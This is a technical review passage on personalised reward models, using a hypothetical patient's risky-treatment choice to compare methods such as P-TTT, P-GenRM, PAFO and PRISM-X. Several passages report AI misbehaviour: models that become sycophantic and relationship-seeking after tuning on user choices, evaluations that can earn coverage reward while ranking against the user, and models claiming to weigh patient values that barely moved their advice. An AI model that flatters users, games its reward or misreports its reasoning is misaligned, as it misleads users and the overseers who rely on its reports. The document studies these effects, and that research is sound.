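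A shared policy works better when one answer can satisfy both groups. In one of Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments, 80% of users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones, and the max–min model learned to write short, positive reviews. In a larger test, its answers beat the original model's 57.5% of the time for one group and 60% for the other. For a model trained with a pooled reward on a 6:1 mix, the figures were 54.8% and 48%. No recommendation can combine the operation and the drug treatment in this way.

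The max–min policy can also depend on an arbitrary number. Adding 1 to both of the risk-takers' scores doesn't change their predicted choices. But they would then score at least 1 even if the assistant always recommended the drug, so the max–min policy would recommend the drug to everybody. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of the types' scores avoid this dependence, which rules out max–min.

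Chidambaram and colleagues instead minimise the largest regret among the user types. A type's regret is how much lower its score is under the shared policy than under its own best policy, so adding a constant to all of a type's scores doesn't change its regret. On the opinion questions, the largest regret was 1.73 with their method and 3.18 with pooled training. In the example of the hundred patients, however, minimising the largest regret still means recommending each treatment half the time.

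When a choice affects only the patient, a shared policy is mainly useful if the assistant can't tell which type the patient belongs to. If it can tell, it has little reason to compromise between one patient's recommendation and another's.

### Differences within a type

The model assigns even a correctly classified user the average preferences of their type. In the updating example, some risk-takers might choose the riskier option every time and others 60% of the time, for an average of 80%. Even for someone who always chooses the riskier option, the model will never predict that choice with more than 80% probability, however many of their past choices it is given. If the type's average member prefers the safer option in a particular pair, the model will rank that option first for everyone in the type.

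The climber who takes risks on rock but not with money is harder to represent. Suppose the only types are people who are bold in everything and people who are cautious in everything. Ten choices of riskier climbs and ten of safer investments cancel exactly as evidence of her type, so her probability of being a risk-taker returns to 0.15. The model then gives her a 29% chance of choosing the riskier option in each area. Representing every combination of bold and cautious across five areas of life would take 2⁵ = 32 types, whereas a model with shared features could use five weights.

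Adding types leaves fewer people to train each one. A thousand users spread over 32 types would average about 31 per type, and rare combinations would have far fewer. Park and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between bias, from grouping people who differ, and variance, from training each model on less data.

If K is small, a rare pattern may not get its own type. In the earlier example, where answer length matters in far more pairs than risk, a mixture with two types will most likely separate people by length. If 15% of the users in each type are risk-takers, both scoring functions will score the safer option higher. More choices from a risk-taker will then mainly reduce the model's uncertainty about whether that person likes long answers.

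## Conditioning on a person's history or own words

Suppose a patient writes to an assistant that they value a small chance of full recovery more than a guaranteed partial recovery. Most of the models described so far can't use this statement, because they learn about a user only from labelled pairs. A language model can read both the statement and the patient's earlier choices as text, so the developer doesn't need to store a vector for the patient or assign them to a type.

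### A reason, a scope and a trade-off

A label records only that the patient chose the operation over the drug treatment. On the earlier scale, where full health scores 1 and lasting harm scores 0, that choice implies that the patient scores the drug's half-recovery below 0.7. If "a small chance" means 20%, the sentence implies a score below 0.2. Learning that from choices alone would take a series of them at different odds.

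The sentence also gives the patient's reason for the choice. Another patient might choose the operation because they dislike taking pills or trust the surgeon, and the label would be the same. The sentence is only about recovery from an illness, so it gives no information about the patient's savings.

The patient's sentence still leaves open what they expect to happen if the operation fails. They may have assumed that failure would leave them as they are now, which they score at 0.3. A 20% chance of a cure is then worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44, so they could score a half-recovery at 0.4 and still prefer the operation. But if failure brings lasting harm, scored at 0, the same chance is worth only 0.2, and this patient would refuse the operation. A model that reads the sentence has to work out which case the patient had in mind, or score both treatments without knowing. The sentence alone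 also can't show whether the patient has thought the choice through.

### Earlier choices in the prompt

The simplest way to use a person's history is to put it in the prompt. The model receives several earlier pairs of answers, each marked with the user's choice, followed by a new answer to score. The model's parameters are the same for every user.

*Using Context Is Not Enough* reports a swap test of such models, like the one Kim and Kim ran on VPL. When the researchers reversed the labels in the prompt, only 14% of the previously correct predictions changed. Including the history raised one model's accuracy on its training data from 48% to 97%, so the models did use it in some way, but the same model reached only 53% on new pairs. The researchers suspect that it relied on shortcuts, such as which questions a user had asked before. For a patient, that would mean using the fact that they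 had compared treatments but not which ones they chose.

Their remedy, P-TTT, uses each earlier pair to make a small change to some of the network's weights. In a simplified version with one network block, the gap between the scores of new options A and B changes by

$$c\sum_i \big(k_i^{\text{chosen}}-k_i^{\text{rejected}}\big)\cdot\big(k_A-k_B\big),$$

where k is the network's internal description of an option and c is a constant. An earlier choice therefore raises A's score relative to B's if the difference between A and B resembles the difference between what the user chose and what they rejected. Reversing every label reverses the whole change. With P-TTT, 78% of the correct predictions flipped.

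The table gives accuracy in per cent on UltraFeedback-P for a model with half a billion parameters.

| How the model receives the user's choices | Two types | Four types |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (pooled model) | 49.9 | 58.4 |
| Text in the prompt | 53.3 | 60.5 |
| A written summary | 51.8 | 58.9 |
| VPL's encoder | 50.2 | 57.7 |
| Changes to the weights (P-TTT) | 75.4 | 64.0 |

Larger models may use the labels better than this one did. Like the models with shared features, P-TTT needs a description of treatments that separates risk from quality.

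### A persona written from choices

Ryan and colleagues' SynthesizeMe method turns a user's choices into a short written description called a persona. A language model first predicts which of two answers the user preferred and explains why. The system discards the explanations for wrong predictions. It repeats this ten times and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts some held-back choices. The language model then writes a persona from that set, and the system uses the persona to pick the most informative earlier choices as examples. The persona and examples go into the prompt of a model that judges new pairs of answers.

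A model can predict a person's choice correctly but be wrong about the reason for it. A patient might choose a quick, risky operation because they want the fastest treatment or because they will gamble for a full recovery. Held-out choices can distinguish these explanations only if some of them involve a slow treatment with a small chance of a cure, or a quick and safe one.

Ryan and colleagues tested SynthesizeMe on real users of two chatbot platforms, Chatbot Arena and PRISM. They kept only pairs on which five language-model judges disagreed. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge, the accuracies in per cent were:

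| Information about the user | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7 | 54.4 |
| Persona | 53.7 | 53.8 |
| Examples | 62.0 | 57.8 |
| Persona and examples | 62.0 | 57.0 |

The gain came from the examples. Personas helped an 8-billion-parameter judge more, raising its accuracy on Chatbot Arena from 53.7% to 59.2% with a persona-writing prompt developed using the larger model. But a pooled reward model, trained on thousands of comparisons from the same platforms, reached 71.5% and 63.5% without information about the user. On average, knowing what most people on a platform prefer helped more than a persona did.

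The personas also seem fairly generic. PRISM participants had written a sentence or two about what they wanted from an AI model, and Ryan and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini whether each persona matched a given statement. It judged that the largest model's personas matched the right person's statement 56% of the time and a random person's 46% to 47% of the time. Ryan and colleagues also grouped the Chatbot Arena personas into 13 themes, including analytical depth, humour and practical advice. None of the themes was about risk, which is unsurprising since people were comparing chatbot answers.

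### Scoring criteria for one user

A persona written once applies to every later request, so a remark about surgery could affect the scoring of holiday plans. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead has the model write a new persona for each request. The model receives the request, a sample of the user's earlier choices, any preferences the user has stated, and the answers to compare. It then writes the persona, a list of weighted scoring criteria, and a score for each answer.

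For the patient, the criteria might be full recovery with a weight of 70%, convenience with 20% and safety with 10%. If the operation scores 9, 5 and 3 and the drug scores 5, 8 and 9, the operation's weighted total is 7.6 and the drug's is 6.0. With equal weights, the drug would win by 7.3 to 5.7. The weights can therefore express the patient's trade-off, and anyone can read them and see why the operation came first. But if "full recovery" measures only whether a cure is possible, an operation with a 2% chance of success would also get a 9.

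Training starts by imitating examples that a stronger model wrote. It continues with reinforcement learning, in which the reward is

$$R = 0.5 \times \text{coverage} + 1 \times \text{correct}.$$

Another model scores coverage from 0 to 1, based on how well the written evaluation reflects the user's stated preferences. "Correct" is 1 if the answer the user chose got the higher score. An evaluation that repeats the patient's sentence and then ranks the drug first can still receive 0.5. The correctness term discourages this, but only if the training data include people who made choices like the patient's.

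On Ryan and colleagues' test, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 72.7% on Chatbot Arena and 65.3% on PRISM, compared with 67.2% and 63.3% for a pooled model of the same size. With OpenAI's o3 as the judge, writing a persona for each request also beat using SynthesizeMe's fixed personas, by 63.9% to 58.5% on PRISM.

Zhang and colleagues separately measured how much users' own words helped o3 predict their choices in a sample of PRISM data. With no information about the user, o3 predicted 62.4% of choices. Adding the user's self-description raised this to 63.2%, and adding the user's instructions about how an AI should answer raised it to 64.2%. A persona, those instructions and the user's ratings of criteria such as factuality and creativity together raised it to 66.2%. Age, employment and other demographic facts did about as well as the self-description, at 63.3%.

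P-GenRM can also score each answer as similar users would, then add the average of those scores to the average of the user's own. This raised accuracy on Chatbot Arena to 75.9% when the model combined 16 evaluations for the user with eight for similar users. With 16 of each, accuracy fell to 72.6%. Because the two averages have equal weight, similar users' scores could outweigh the patient's preference. Suppose the evaluations for the patient average 8 for the operation and 6 for the drug, while those for people with similar tastes in chatbot answers average 4 and 7. The totals are 12 for the operation and 13 for the drug, so the model ranks the drug first even though the patient's own scores favor the operation.

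### Choices between food lotteries

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, also give a model a user's earlier choices, but as numbers instead of text. For each pair, the input is the difference between the options' features, φ, and a label z, which is +1 or −1. Their simplest model predicts a new choice by comparing it with the N earlier ones:

$$P = \sigma\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N} z_l\,\phi_l^{\top}U\phi_{\text{new}}\right).$$

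Training fixes the matrix U, and the earlier choices do the rest.

They prove that this model can stay wrong about some new people however many of their choices it is given. The average label does not rise in proportion to the strength of a preference. It is 0.46 when one option scores 1 point higher than the other, and 0.96 when it scores 4 points higher. A multiplier that correctly turns 0.46 into 1 turns 0.96 into about 2.1 instead of 4, so the model predicts an 89% chance of a choice that the person makes 98% of the time. With several features, these errors can also change which option the model ranks first. The fixed multiplier causes this limit, since fitting a person's weights by logistic regression recovers the strengths from enough choices.

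Sun and colleagues' solution is to record how long each choice took. In a standard model of quick decisions, people decide faster when their preference is stronger, and the score gap equals

$$\frac{\text{average label}}{2\times\text{average response time}}.$$

One test of the idea used real choices under risk from an earlier experiment. In it, 42 people rated foods from −10 to 10 and then chose between pairs of foods, knowing that they would receive one item from the chosen pair at random. The features for each pair were the person's ratings of the two foods, x₁ and x₂, along with their squares and product. A weighted sum of these can represent a taste for risk, because the variance of the outcome is (x₁² + x₂² − 2x₁x₂)/4. The ratings already measure how much each person likes each food, so the person's earlier choices can show how they treat the gamble.

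A GPT-2 model given 16 earlier choices from each person outside the training group correctly predicted 63.1% of their new choices without response times and 70.5% with them. Given four earlier choices, it correctly predicted 58.1% and 60.5%. Sun and colleagues report no pooled model on this data, so the gain over the population's ranking is unknown.

The method would need care with major decisions. A patient who deliberates for months over surgery may have a firm preference and a great deal at stake, but the formula would treat the delay as a sign of near-indifference.

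### A questionnaire about values

Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, start from a 57-item questionnaire instead of choices. Each item describes a person, and the user rates how similar that person is to them. The answers give a score u for each of 19 values, relative to the user's own average. A language model then gives each value a relevance r of 0, 0.5 or 1 for the current request. The system multiplies the two,

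$$s_v = u_v \times r_v,$$

and passes the two highest-scoring values to the assistant. This steers what an assistant writes and does not involve a reward model, although a developer could use the selected values as scoring criteria.

The researchers sampled 152 varied profiles from a survey of 959 Americans and paired them with scenarios in which values conflict. GPT-4o-mini rated the values each answer expressed. The rank correlation between these ratings and the user's profile was 0.13 without personalisation, 0.29 when the prompt contained the whole profile, and 0.37 with selected values. It reached 0.52 when they also fine-tuned the model for individual values. Human raters saw a smaller difference. On a scale from 1 to 6, they rated expression of the selected values at 4.62 in answers from the prompting method and 4.44 in ordinary answers.

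Selection can remove the value that explains the patient's choice. The patient might score 0.9 for caring about family, 0.8 for independence and 0.6 for personal security. For a question about surgery, the model might give security a relevance of 1 and the other two 0.5. The products are then 0.45 for family, 0.40 for independence and 0.60 for security, so independence drops out because its product is lowest. If the patient wants a full recovery in order to live independently, the system has discarded the reason for the choice and ranked security first, and the patient's one sentence would have been a better guide.

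### A benchmark built from personal criteria

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, test whether reward models prefer the answer that suits a particular person. They use LaMP-QA, a collection of questions people posted online with longer explanations of what they wanted to know. LaMP-QA treats the key points of each explanation as the criteria for a good answer (*Rubric-Aware On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Personalization*, 2026). Ma and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash write one answer that met the criteria and another that avoided them. The 2,830 pairs cover arts and entertainment, lifestyle and personal development, and society and culture.

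Human annotators rated the chosen answers about 4.9 out of 5 on the personal criteria and the rejected ones about 1.5. The rejected answers also scored 0.4 to 0.7 points lower on general helpfulness, so a model could get some pairs right without using any information about the person.

The best model was Gemini 3 Flash itself, with 72.4%, 75.9% and 75.5% in the three areas. No model reached 76% in any area, and newer models appear to have no published scores yet. The tested models saw only the question and the answers, so these scores measure how accurate a model can be using general standards alone. Adding the user's earlier posts to the prompt lowered accuracy for models not trained to use them, but first predicting the user's criteria from those posts often raised it. When Gemini received the true criteria, it scored between 97.8% and 99.1%. A high score was likely because the answers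 were written to fit or avoid those criteria, but the gap suggests that working out a person's criteria is harder than applying them.

The benchmark does not appear to contain choices under risk. Its criteria are mostly points an answer should cover, such as how a bored doctoral student might talk to a supervisor. A model could score well by checking whether an answer discusses full recovery, even if it could not rank a risky operation above a safe drug.

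### When the patient's sentence is misread

A scorer might treat the sentence as a sign of a general love of risk. In a related study of investment advice, *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) asked four GPT models to build portfolios for 1,000 invented clients whose age, income, time horizon and risk tolerance varied almost independently. Stated risk tolerance accounted for 57% to 88% of the weight in simple models that predicted most of the GPT models' decisions, and income hardly mattered. This shows that a single statement about risk can outweigh other facts that should limit its effect. But the clients had stated their tolerance as investors, so the study doesn't show that a remark about surgery would affect a portfolio.

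The sentence could also lead to a stereotype. A persona written from it might describe the patient as adventurous and impulsive, and a scorer given only that persona would then favour quick answers and daring holidays. Keeping the original sentence beside the persona would at least show what it applied to.

Or the scorer might interpret the sentence correctly but give it too little weight. The pooled model put the drug treatment 1.73 ahead of the operation. If the sentence moves the gap by 1.2 in the operation's favour, the predicted chance that the patient chooses the operation rises from 15% to 37%, but the drug still leads by 0.53, so the ranking is still the majority's.

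*Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) found that Llama leaned towards low risk by default and GPT towards moderately high risk, and that describing an investor to the models shifted them by different amounts. Poole and Jahanbakhsh found that power and achievement were the hardest values to bring out, and suggest that these values conflict with the model's "prosocial, cautious tendencies".

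*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) provides the closest evidence on a sentence like the patient's. Basu gave four language models two case descriptions, one about cancer and one about heart disease, and added different patient statements. In one statement, the patient was willing to take higher risks for a chance at better outcomes. In another, the patient wanted the safest option even if it might help less. Each model recommended a treatment and rated its aggressiveness from 1 to 5. Statements about risk moved this rating by about 1.2 points on average, the largest effect of the six kinds of preference tested. Across all preferences, the average shift was between 0.5 and 1.1 points, depending on the model, even though the models reported taking the patient's values into account every time.

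Asking one model to list the patient's values before deciding slightly reduced its response, and making it score each treatment against several criteria slightly increased it, but neither difference was statistically significant. Basu ran each combination only once. The ratings are the models' own, so they don't show whether a recommended treatment changed.

These models were giving advice, not scoring options for training. There seems to be no published test of whether a stated attitude to risk changes a reward model's ranking. *RMGAP* (2026) has a suitable design, in which the prompt states a preference and the reward model ranks four answers. It also rewords the prompt to check whether the ranking stays the same. For the patient, a developer could score the operation and the drug with the patient's sentence in the prompt, with its opposite and with neither, while raising the operation's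 chance of a cure from 2% to 90%. With the patient's sentence, the operation should start to outscore the drug at a lower chance of a cure than without it, and rewording the sentence should not change that threshold. The sentence should also not change the ranking of two pension funds.

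## Rare preferences and tests with real people

Suppose a patient agrees with the majority on 90 of 100 pairs of treatments and prefers the riskier option on the other ten. A pooled reward model that always predicts the majority's choice is right about this patient 90% of the time, yet it is wrong on every pair where the patient's taste for risk matters. If f is the share of disagreement pairs, overall accuracy is

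$$A = (1-f)\,A_{\text{agree}} + f\,A_{\text{disagree}}.$$

A user-conditioned model might get seven of the ten disagreement pairs right but get seven of the other ninety wrong, perhaps because it overestimates the patient's willingness to take risks. Its overall accuracy would still be 90%, which a model with no information about the patient could also reach, so overall accuracy can't show whether the model has learned anything about the patient.

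Measuring accuracy on disagreement pairs takes a lot of data. If they make up 2% of all pairs, a developer needs about 5,000 pairs to find 100 of them, and the resulting estimate has a standard error of up to five percentage points. Some of the recorded disagreements are also mistakes by the patient. If the patient truly differs from the majority on 10% of pairs and picks the wrong option 5% of the time, the recorded choices will differ from the majority's on 14% of pairs. About a third of those disagreements are mistakes, so even a model with perfect knowledge of the patient's preferences would match the recorded choice on only 68% of the disagreement pairs.

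For *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026) collected about 70,000 ratings of 5,077 AI-generated images from real people, with about 15 people rating each image. They trained a model that combines the image with a user embedding and a description of the user. Given 15 ratings from each new person, the model correctly predicted which of two images that person preferred in 66.3% of pairs. On pairs where people disagreed, its accuracy was 55.2% for new people and 61.4% for people in the training data. A model without user information would score about 50% on those pairs because the test includes people on both sides. For the hypothetical patient, such a model would score zero because the patient is always on the minority side.

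### How the majority outweighs a working user input

Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) argue in *PAFO* that training favours common preferences even when a model has information about the user. Common preferences contribute more often and more consistently to the gradient, the direction in which training changes the model's parameters.

The example of the hundred patients shows how the size of each group affects training. Suppose the user input perfectly identifies the fifteen who want the operation. The model's score gap in favour of the drug treatment is d for the other eighty-five and d − c for the fifteen. Both d and c start at zero, where each choice contributes a gradient of one half. The eighty-five raise d and the fifteen lower it, so the net gradient on d is 42.5 − 7.5 = 35. Only the fifteen affect c, with a gradient of 7.5.

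At first, d therefore grows nearly five times as fast as c, and the model's predictions for the fifteen get worse before they improve. With plain gradient descent, the predicted chance that one of them chooses the operation falls from 50% to about 35% and then slowly recovers. Getting back above 50% takes more than twice as much training as the model needs to predict an 80% chance that one of the eighty-five chooses the drug. With enough training, the model would rank both treatments correctly for everyone. But Zhao and colleagues trained for only one or two passes through the data, which is common for large models, and a penalty on personal parameters would keep c small for longer.

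Mistakes also make the rare preference less consistent. If each of the hundred patients picks the wrong treatment 10% of the time, nearly 40% of the recorded choices for the operation are mistakes, compared with 2% for the drug.

### Minority styles and PAFO's specialists

Zhao and colleagues measured the effect on two datasets of simulated users. In DSP, each request has five answers, written in academic, business, entertainment, literary and plain styles. Of 500 users, 60% always prefer the academic style, 25% prefer the business style, and 5% prefer each of the other three. Every user made 20 choices between their favourite style and another style drawn at random.

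In Personal-LLM, each of 100 users scores answers with their own mixture of ten existing reward models. The minority here is the 15% of users whose choices agree least with those of the other users. The table gives accuracy as a percentage.

| Model | DSP, overall | DSP, minority | DSP, majority | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 71.67 | 31.47 | 78.76 | 56.67 | 87.88 |
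| VPL | 70.24 | 30.91 | 77.18 | 50.33 | 86.71 |
| GPO | 71.55 | 33.73 | 78.22 | 34.00 | 88.82 |
| P-RLHF | 77.09 | 69.67 | 78.40 | 70.33 | 89.29 |
| P-RLHF, minority choices weighted more | 75.83 | 72.73 | 76.38 | 73.33 | 90.12 |
| PAFO | 78.08 | 74.47 | 78.72 | 75.00 | 91.06 |

GPO, or group preference optimisation, trains a small network to predict a person's choices from a few examples.

The pooled model is right about the minority's preferences only 31% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing, because it has learned a real pattern that is the opposite of what these users want. An assistant trained on its scores would move away from the style they prefer.

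A pooled model that recognised every style perfectly would do worse still. It would rank academic answers first, business answers second and the three rare styles tied for third. Someone who prefers literary answers sees them paired equally often with each of the other four styles. The model would always be wrong when the other answer is academic or business and right half the time when it is in another rare style, so its accuracy would be 25%.

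VPL's 30.91% is close to the pooled figure, as one would expect if its user variable had no effect. P-RLHF, which stores an embedding for each user, ranks the minority's favourites first most of the time, so its user input clearly works. However, it still performs less well for the minority than for the majority.

PAFO is meant to close the remaining gap in three stages. The first trains a version of P-RLHF on everyone's choices, and this model serves as the majority's specialist. The second creates a specialist for each minority group by training a copy of this model further on that group's choices. In the last stage, called distillation, a single "student" model learns from all the specialists. For each pair, the specialist for that user's group supplies a target probability, and training moves the student's prediction towards it. The loss also includes the usual Bradley–Terry term.

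Distillation gives more weight to users whose choices their specialist predicts much better than the student does. Suppose a specialist gives one of the fifteen patients an 88% chance of choosing the operation, while the student gives 30%. The gradient is proportional to the difference, 0.58. For one of the eighty-five, the specialist might give a 90% chance of choosing the drug and the student 88%, a difference of 0.02. The first patient's choice then has 29 times the effect of the second's. Under the ordinary loss, the gradients would be 0.70 and 0.12, a ratio of about six.

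On DSP, a minority specialist used alone reached 82.73% accuracy for minority users, but accuracy for majority users fell from 78.40% to 49.41%. Majority users still had their own embeddings, so much of the ranking must depend on shared parameters, and training on one group's choices changes them for everyone. PAFO's student kept the majority's accuracy and achieved about a third of the specialist's gain for the minority. When Zhao and colleagues replaced distillation with more ordinary training, minority accuracy was 67.40%, lower than P-RLHF's.

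PAFO's advantage over simpler remedies is less certain. On Personal-LLM, its lead over giving minority choices more weight amounts to five of the minority's 300 test choices. On DSP, the extra weight lowered the majority's result by two points, while PAFO did not lower it.

The finished model can be used without knowing a user's group, but training it requires that information. A hospital would have to know which patients belong to the minority before it could train a specialist for them. DSP also makes rare tastes unusually easy to detect, since half of a minority user's choices are against one of the two common styles. A patient who differs from the majority only about risk would provide much less evidence.

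### A separate model for each person

A developer could avoid the majority's influence entirely by training a separate reward model for each person, using only that person's choices. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with seven others on three datasets. It came second overall, behind P-RLHF, which was up to 6% better because it could also learn from other people's choices.

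The benefit depended on how much people disagreed. In one dataset, six simulated users with opposing tastes disagreed on every pair, and the methods' results differed by up to 36%. In another, five real annotators compared Reddit summaries. A majority vote matched 81% to 87% of each annotator's choices, and nearly all the methods performed about equally well.

The third dataset had eight simulated users, one of whom agreed with the majority vote only 33% of the time. The pooled model did not capture this user's preferences. A separate model did, while P-RLHF captured them only in part, even though its average accuracy was higher.

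Separate models need far more data than a patient could provide, as these users each supplied thousands of choices. For new users with 30 to 300 choices, GPO was nearly as accurate as separate models trained on all the data. But in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, its accuracy for the minority was 34% on both datasets, which is a reason to doubt that the average result for new users extends to those with rare preferences.

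Personalisation also damaged abilities unrelated to the user's tastes. Dong and colleagues started with a reward model that already judged safety and reasoning well, then trained it further on individual users' choices. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, safety and reasoning scores fell by up to 20% for the two simulated populations but stayed about the same for the Reddit annotators, whose tastes were more alike.

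A reward model fitted to a patient's preference for a risky operation could also start to give higher scores to wrong dosages or bad arithmetic. Respecting the patient's choice to risk their own health doesn't require either error. A developer would have to test the personalised model on questions with right answers as well as on the patient's own choices.

### The PRISM participants return

Most of the evidence so far comes from simulated users. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead had real people judge models trained on their own earlier choices. The participants had rated chatbot answers for PRISM in 2023. About two years later, 530 of them, born in 52 countries, returned to compare four models without knowing which was which.

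One model was an ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama. Another was the same model tuned on all the PRISM choices together, and the third was tuned with P-RLHF, which gave it an embedding for each participant. The fourth had a description of the participant in its prompt, based either on demographic facts or on a fuller summary by GPT-4o. For some participants, the fourth model was a larger Llama.

Each participant talked with all four models about their values, a controversial subject, their emotional wellbeing and a topic of their choice. They picked the best first answer in each set, then continued the conversations, ranked the models and rated them from 0 to 100. They also said how much they would pay for a weekly subscription.

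| Model | Share of first choices | Odds of being chosen, relative to ordinary Llama | Rating, relative to ordinary Llama | Weekly price, relative to ordinary Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individually tuned | 31.8% | 1.46 | +5.78 | +$0.43 |
| Tuned on pooled choices | 28.5% | 1.31 | +4.33 | +$0.33 |
| Ordinary Llama | 22.0% | 1 | 0 | $0 |
| Personal description in the prompt | 17.7% | 0.80 | −3.61 | −$0.22 |

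Pooled tuning alone produced three-quarters of the improvement in ratings. Individual tuning added a statistically significant 1.46 points out of 100. Its lead in first choices and in price fell just short of significance after correction for multiple tests, and its lead in the final rankings was clearly not significant.

Maerten and colleagues found a similar pattern with images. In a blind comparison, images tuned to the viewer's taste scored 1,065 on an Elo scale, the rating system used in chess. Images tuned to someone else's taste scored 1,038, and untuned images scored 1,016. By the usual Elo formula, viewers would prefer an image tuned to their own taste over one tuned to another person's about 54% of the time.

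The answers based on personal descriptions may have done poorly mainly because they were the shortest. Every extra 100 characters in a first answer multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57. After Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the disadvantage disappeared from the choices and rankings. The individually tuned model still had a significant lead over ordinary Llama, so its embeddings may have captured something besides a liking for long answers. The prompts were also simple and the models small, so a better system might use the same descriptions more effectively.

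### Agreement that looks like personalisation

Tuning on people's choices made the models more sycophantic, meaning they agreed too readily and flattered the user. In GPT-5.4's ratings from 1 to 10, sycophancy rose by 0.50, relationship-seeking (such as presenting themselves as a friend) by 0.63, and specificity by 0.46. With length and the other traits held constant, participants rated a conversation 2.25 points higher for each extra point of sycophancy and 4.88 points higher for each extra point of specificity.

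Multiplying the two figures for sycophancy gives a rough estimate of its contribution, about 1.1 rating points, which is almost as large as the whole gain from individual tuning. Both tuned models became more sycophantic, so sycophancy doesn't explain the difference between them.

A sycophantic assistant could appear to respect a patient's taste for risk without representing it. It would praise one of the fifteen who said they had chosen the operation, and praise one of the eighty-five just as warmly for choosing the drug. Both patients might rate it highly, but it would have no basis for predicting what either wants before they say so. A test should therefore hide the patient's current choice from the model.

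In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 participants ask a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. Some used a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations or had a profile from a questionnaire. These participants recognised that it knew about them, but they didn't find it more useful or feel closer to it than the control group did. After the first session, they were less inclined to take its advice. The experiment changed the chatbot's prompt, not a reward model.

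### Simulated participants

Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, based on the person's demographic details and their own descriptions of their values and what they wanted from AI. In one version, GPT-4o ranked the real participant's conversations. In the other, it held new conversations with the four models and ranked those.

Averaged over everyone, the simulated rankings were very similar to the real ones, with correlations of 0.99 and 0.98 between the models' estimated strengths. They were much worse at identifying what one person liked:

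| Source of the ranking | Agreement with the person's favourite model |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o, after its own conversations | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o, reading the person's conversations | 40.1% |
| The person's own ratings | 68.8% |

The last row compares two answers from the same participant about the same conversations, so it is a practical upper limit. A simulation can reproduce the population's ranking while getting most individuals wrong, so a test that relies on one can fail in the same way as the pooled model.

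The order of the models also strongly influenced GPT-4o's rankings. After its own conversations, it ranked the first model best 45% of the time and the last one 7%, while real participants showed only a slight preference for the last position. The simulated people raised generic policy questions such as universal basic income and avoided subjects such as abortion that real participants brought up. They were also more alike than the real participants, especially when discussing emotional wellbeing.

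Unlike these role-played participants, the simulated users in DSP and UltraFeedback-P follow a fixed rule. They are useful for checking whether a method can recover a known preference.

AI judges can also score answers too highly. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) found that human judges considered personalised answers no better than generic ones in 54.6% of cases, while language models gave the personalised answers inflated scores. The human judges were not the users whose conversations supplied the personal information, so they may have missed some benefits.

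The same study also found errors at an earlier step, when a language model extracted facts about users from their conversations. Annotators found problems with 22% more of the facts from real conversations than from synthetic ones. The most common fault among doubtful cases was overgeneralisation, such as concluding from one translation request that someone was learning French. A system could similarly conclude from one question about surgery that a patient likes taking risks.

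### Why individual tuning added so little

PRISM contains only about five conversations and 46 ratings per person, far fewer than the choices each annotator made in P-RLHF's original test. This lack of data is an obvious explanation for the small gain in PRISM-X.

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, provide evidence that it isn't the only one. Their November 2026 study splits each user's weights on shared features into a common part and a personal part:

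$$w_u = \bar{w} + \delta_u.$$

Setting every δ to zero gives everyone the same ranking, so the change in accuracy measures the value of personalisation. In a test on Community Alignment, a large collection of real people's choices between chatbot answers, the change was less than a tenth of a percentage point. The test used 200 people with a median of 225 pairs each. Restricting it to people with at least 250 pairs made no difference. For new users with five choices each, fitting a personal part lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. A test on PRISM also found no reliable benefit from personalisation.

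Eldagla and colleagues then checked whether their method could find individual preferences at all. With simulated users who had opposing tastes, a person's own weights predicted their choices about 40 points better than another person's did. The researchers also added an artificial disagreement to the PRISM data by making two groups prefer opposite directions. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so even PRISM's few choices per person were enough to recover a strong preference.

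This favours weak disagreement as the explanation, at least for the kinds of answers in these datasets. The question remains open for risk, because the artificial preference affected every pair, whereas a taste for risk might affect 2% of them. A method that recovers the artificial preference could easily miss the rarer one, and Eldagla and colleagues say their results don't rule out weaker preferences.

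Eldagla and colleagues also found a fault in the published code for LoRe, the method that mixes shared scoring functions with nonnegative weights. The code formatted rejected answers differently from chosen ones, so a model could identify the chosen answer from its brackets and quotation marks. Correcting this lowered accuracy from about 98% to 59%, no better than the reward model LoRe started from. They report that LoRe's developers indicated the fault had affected the published accuracies. LoRe's ten-point gain for PRISM participants, after about four choices each, is therefore no longer good evidence that personalisation works with so little data.

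The method may also have limited the gain in PRISM-X. Each participant's embedding was a mixture of only ten shared components, half of the training loss did not depend on the user, and training made a single pass through the data. All three choices favour common preferences over rare ones. But Eldagla and colleagues used neither the user-independent loss nor the single-pass training, and they found no benefit on PRISM either.

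Kirk and colleagues also suggest that a model tuned on pooled choices can adapt to users indirectly, because people ask about different things and the model can learn which answers suit each kind of request. Like MiCRo's router, this wouldn't help two patients who ask the same question but want different answers.

The average gain of 1.46 points could also come from a large benefit to a few people. If one participant in twenty gained 29 points and nobody else gained anything, the average would be 1.45 points. Finding such people would require repeated comparisons for each participant, especially since participants often rated one model highest but ranked another first.

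PRISM-X participants judged conversations with assistants, where many people value the same qualities, such as specific advice. The study did not test choices under risk. People could disagree much more sharply about whether to choose the operation or the drug treatment, but if only a few wanted the operation, the benefit to them might not show up in an average over 530 participants.
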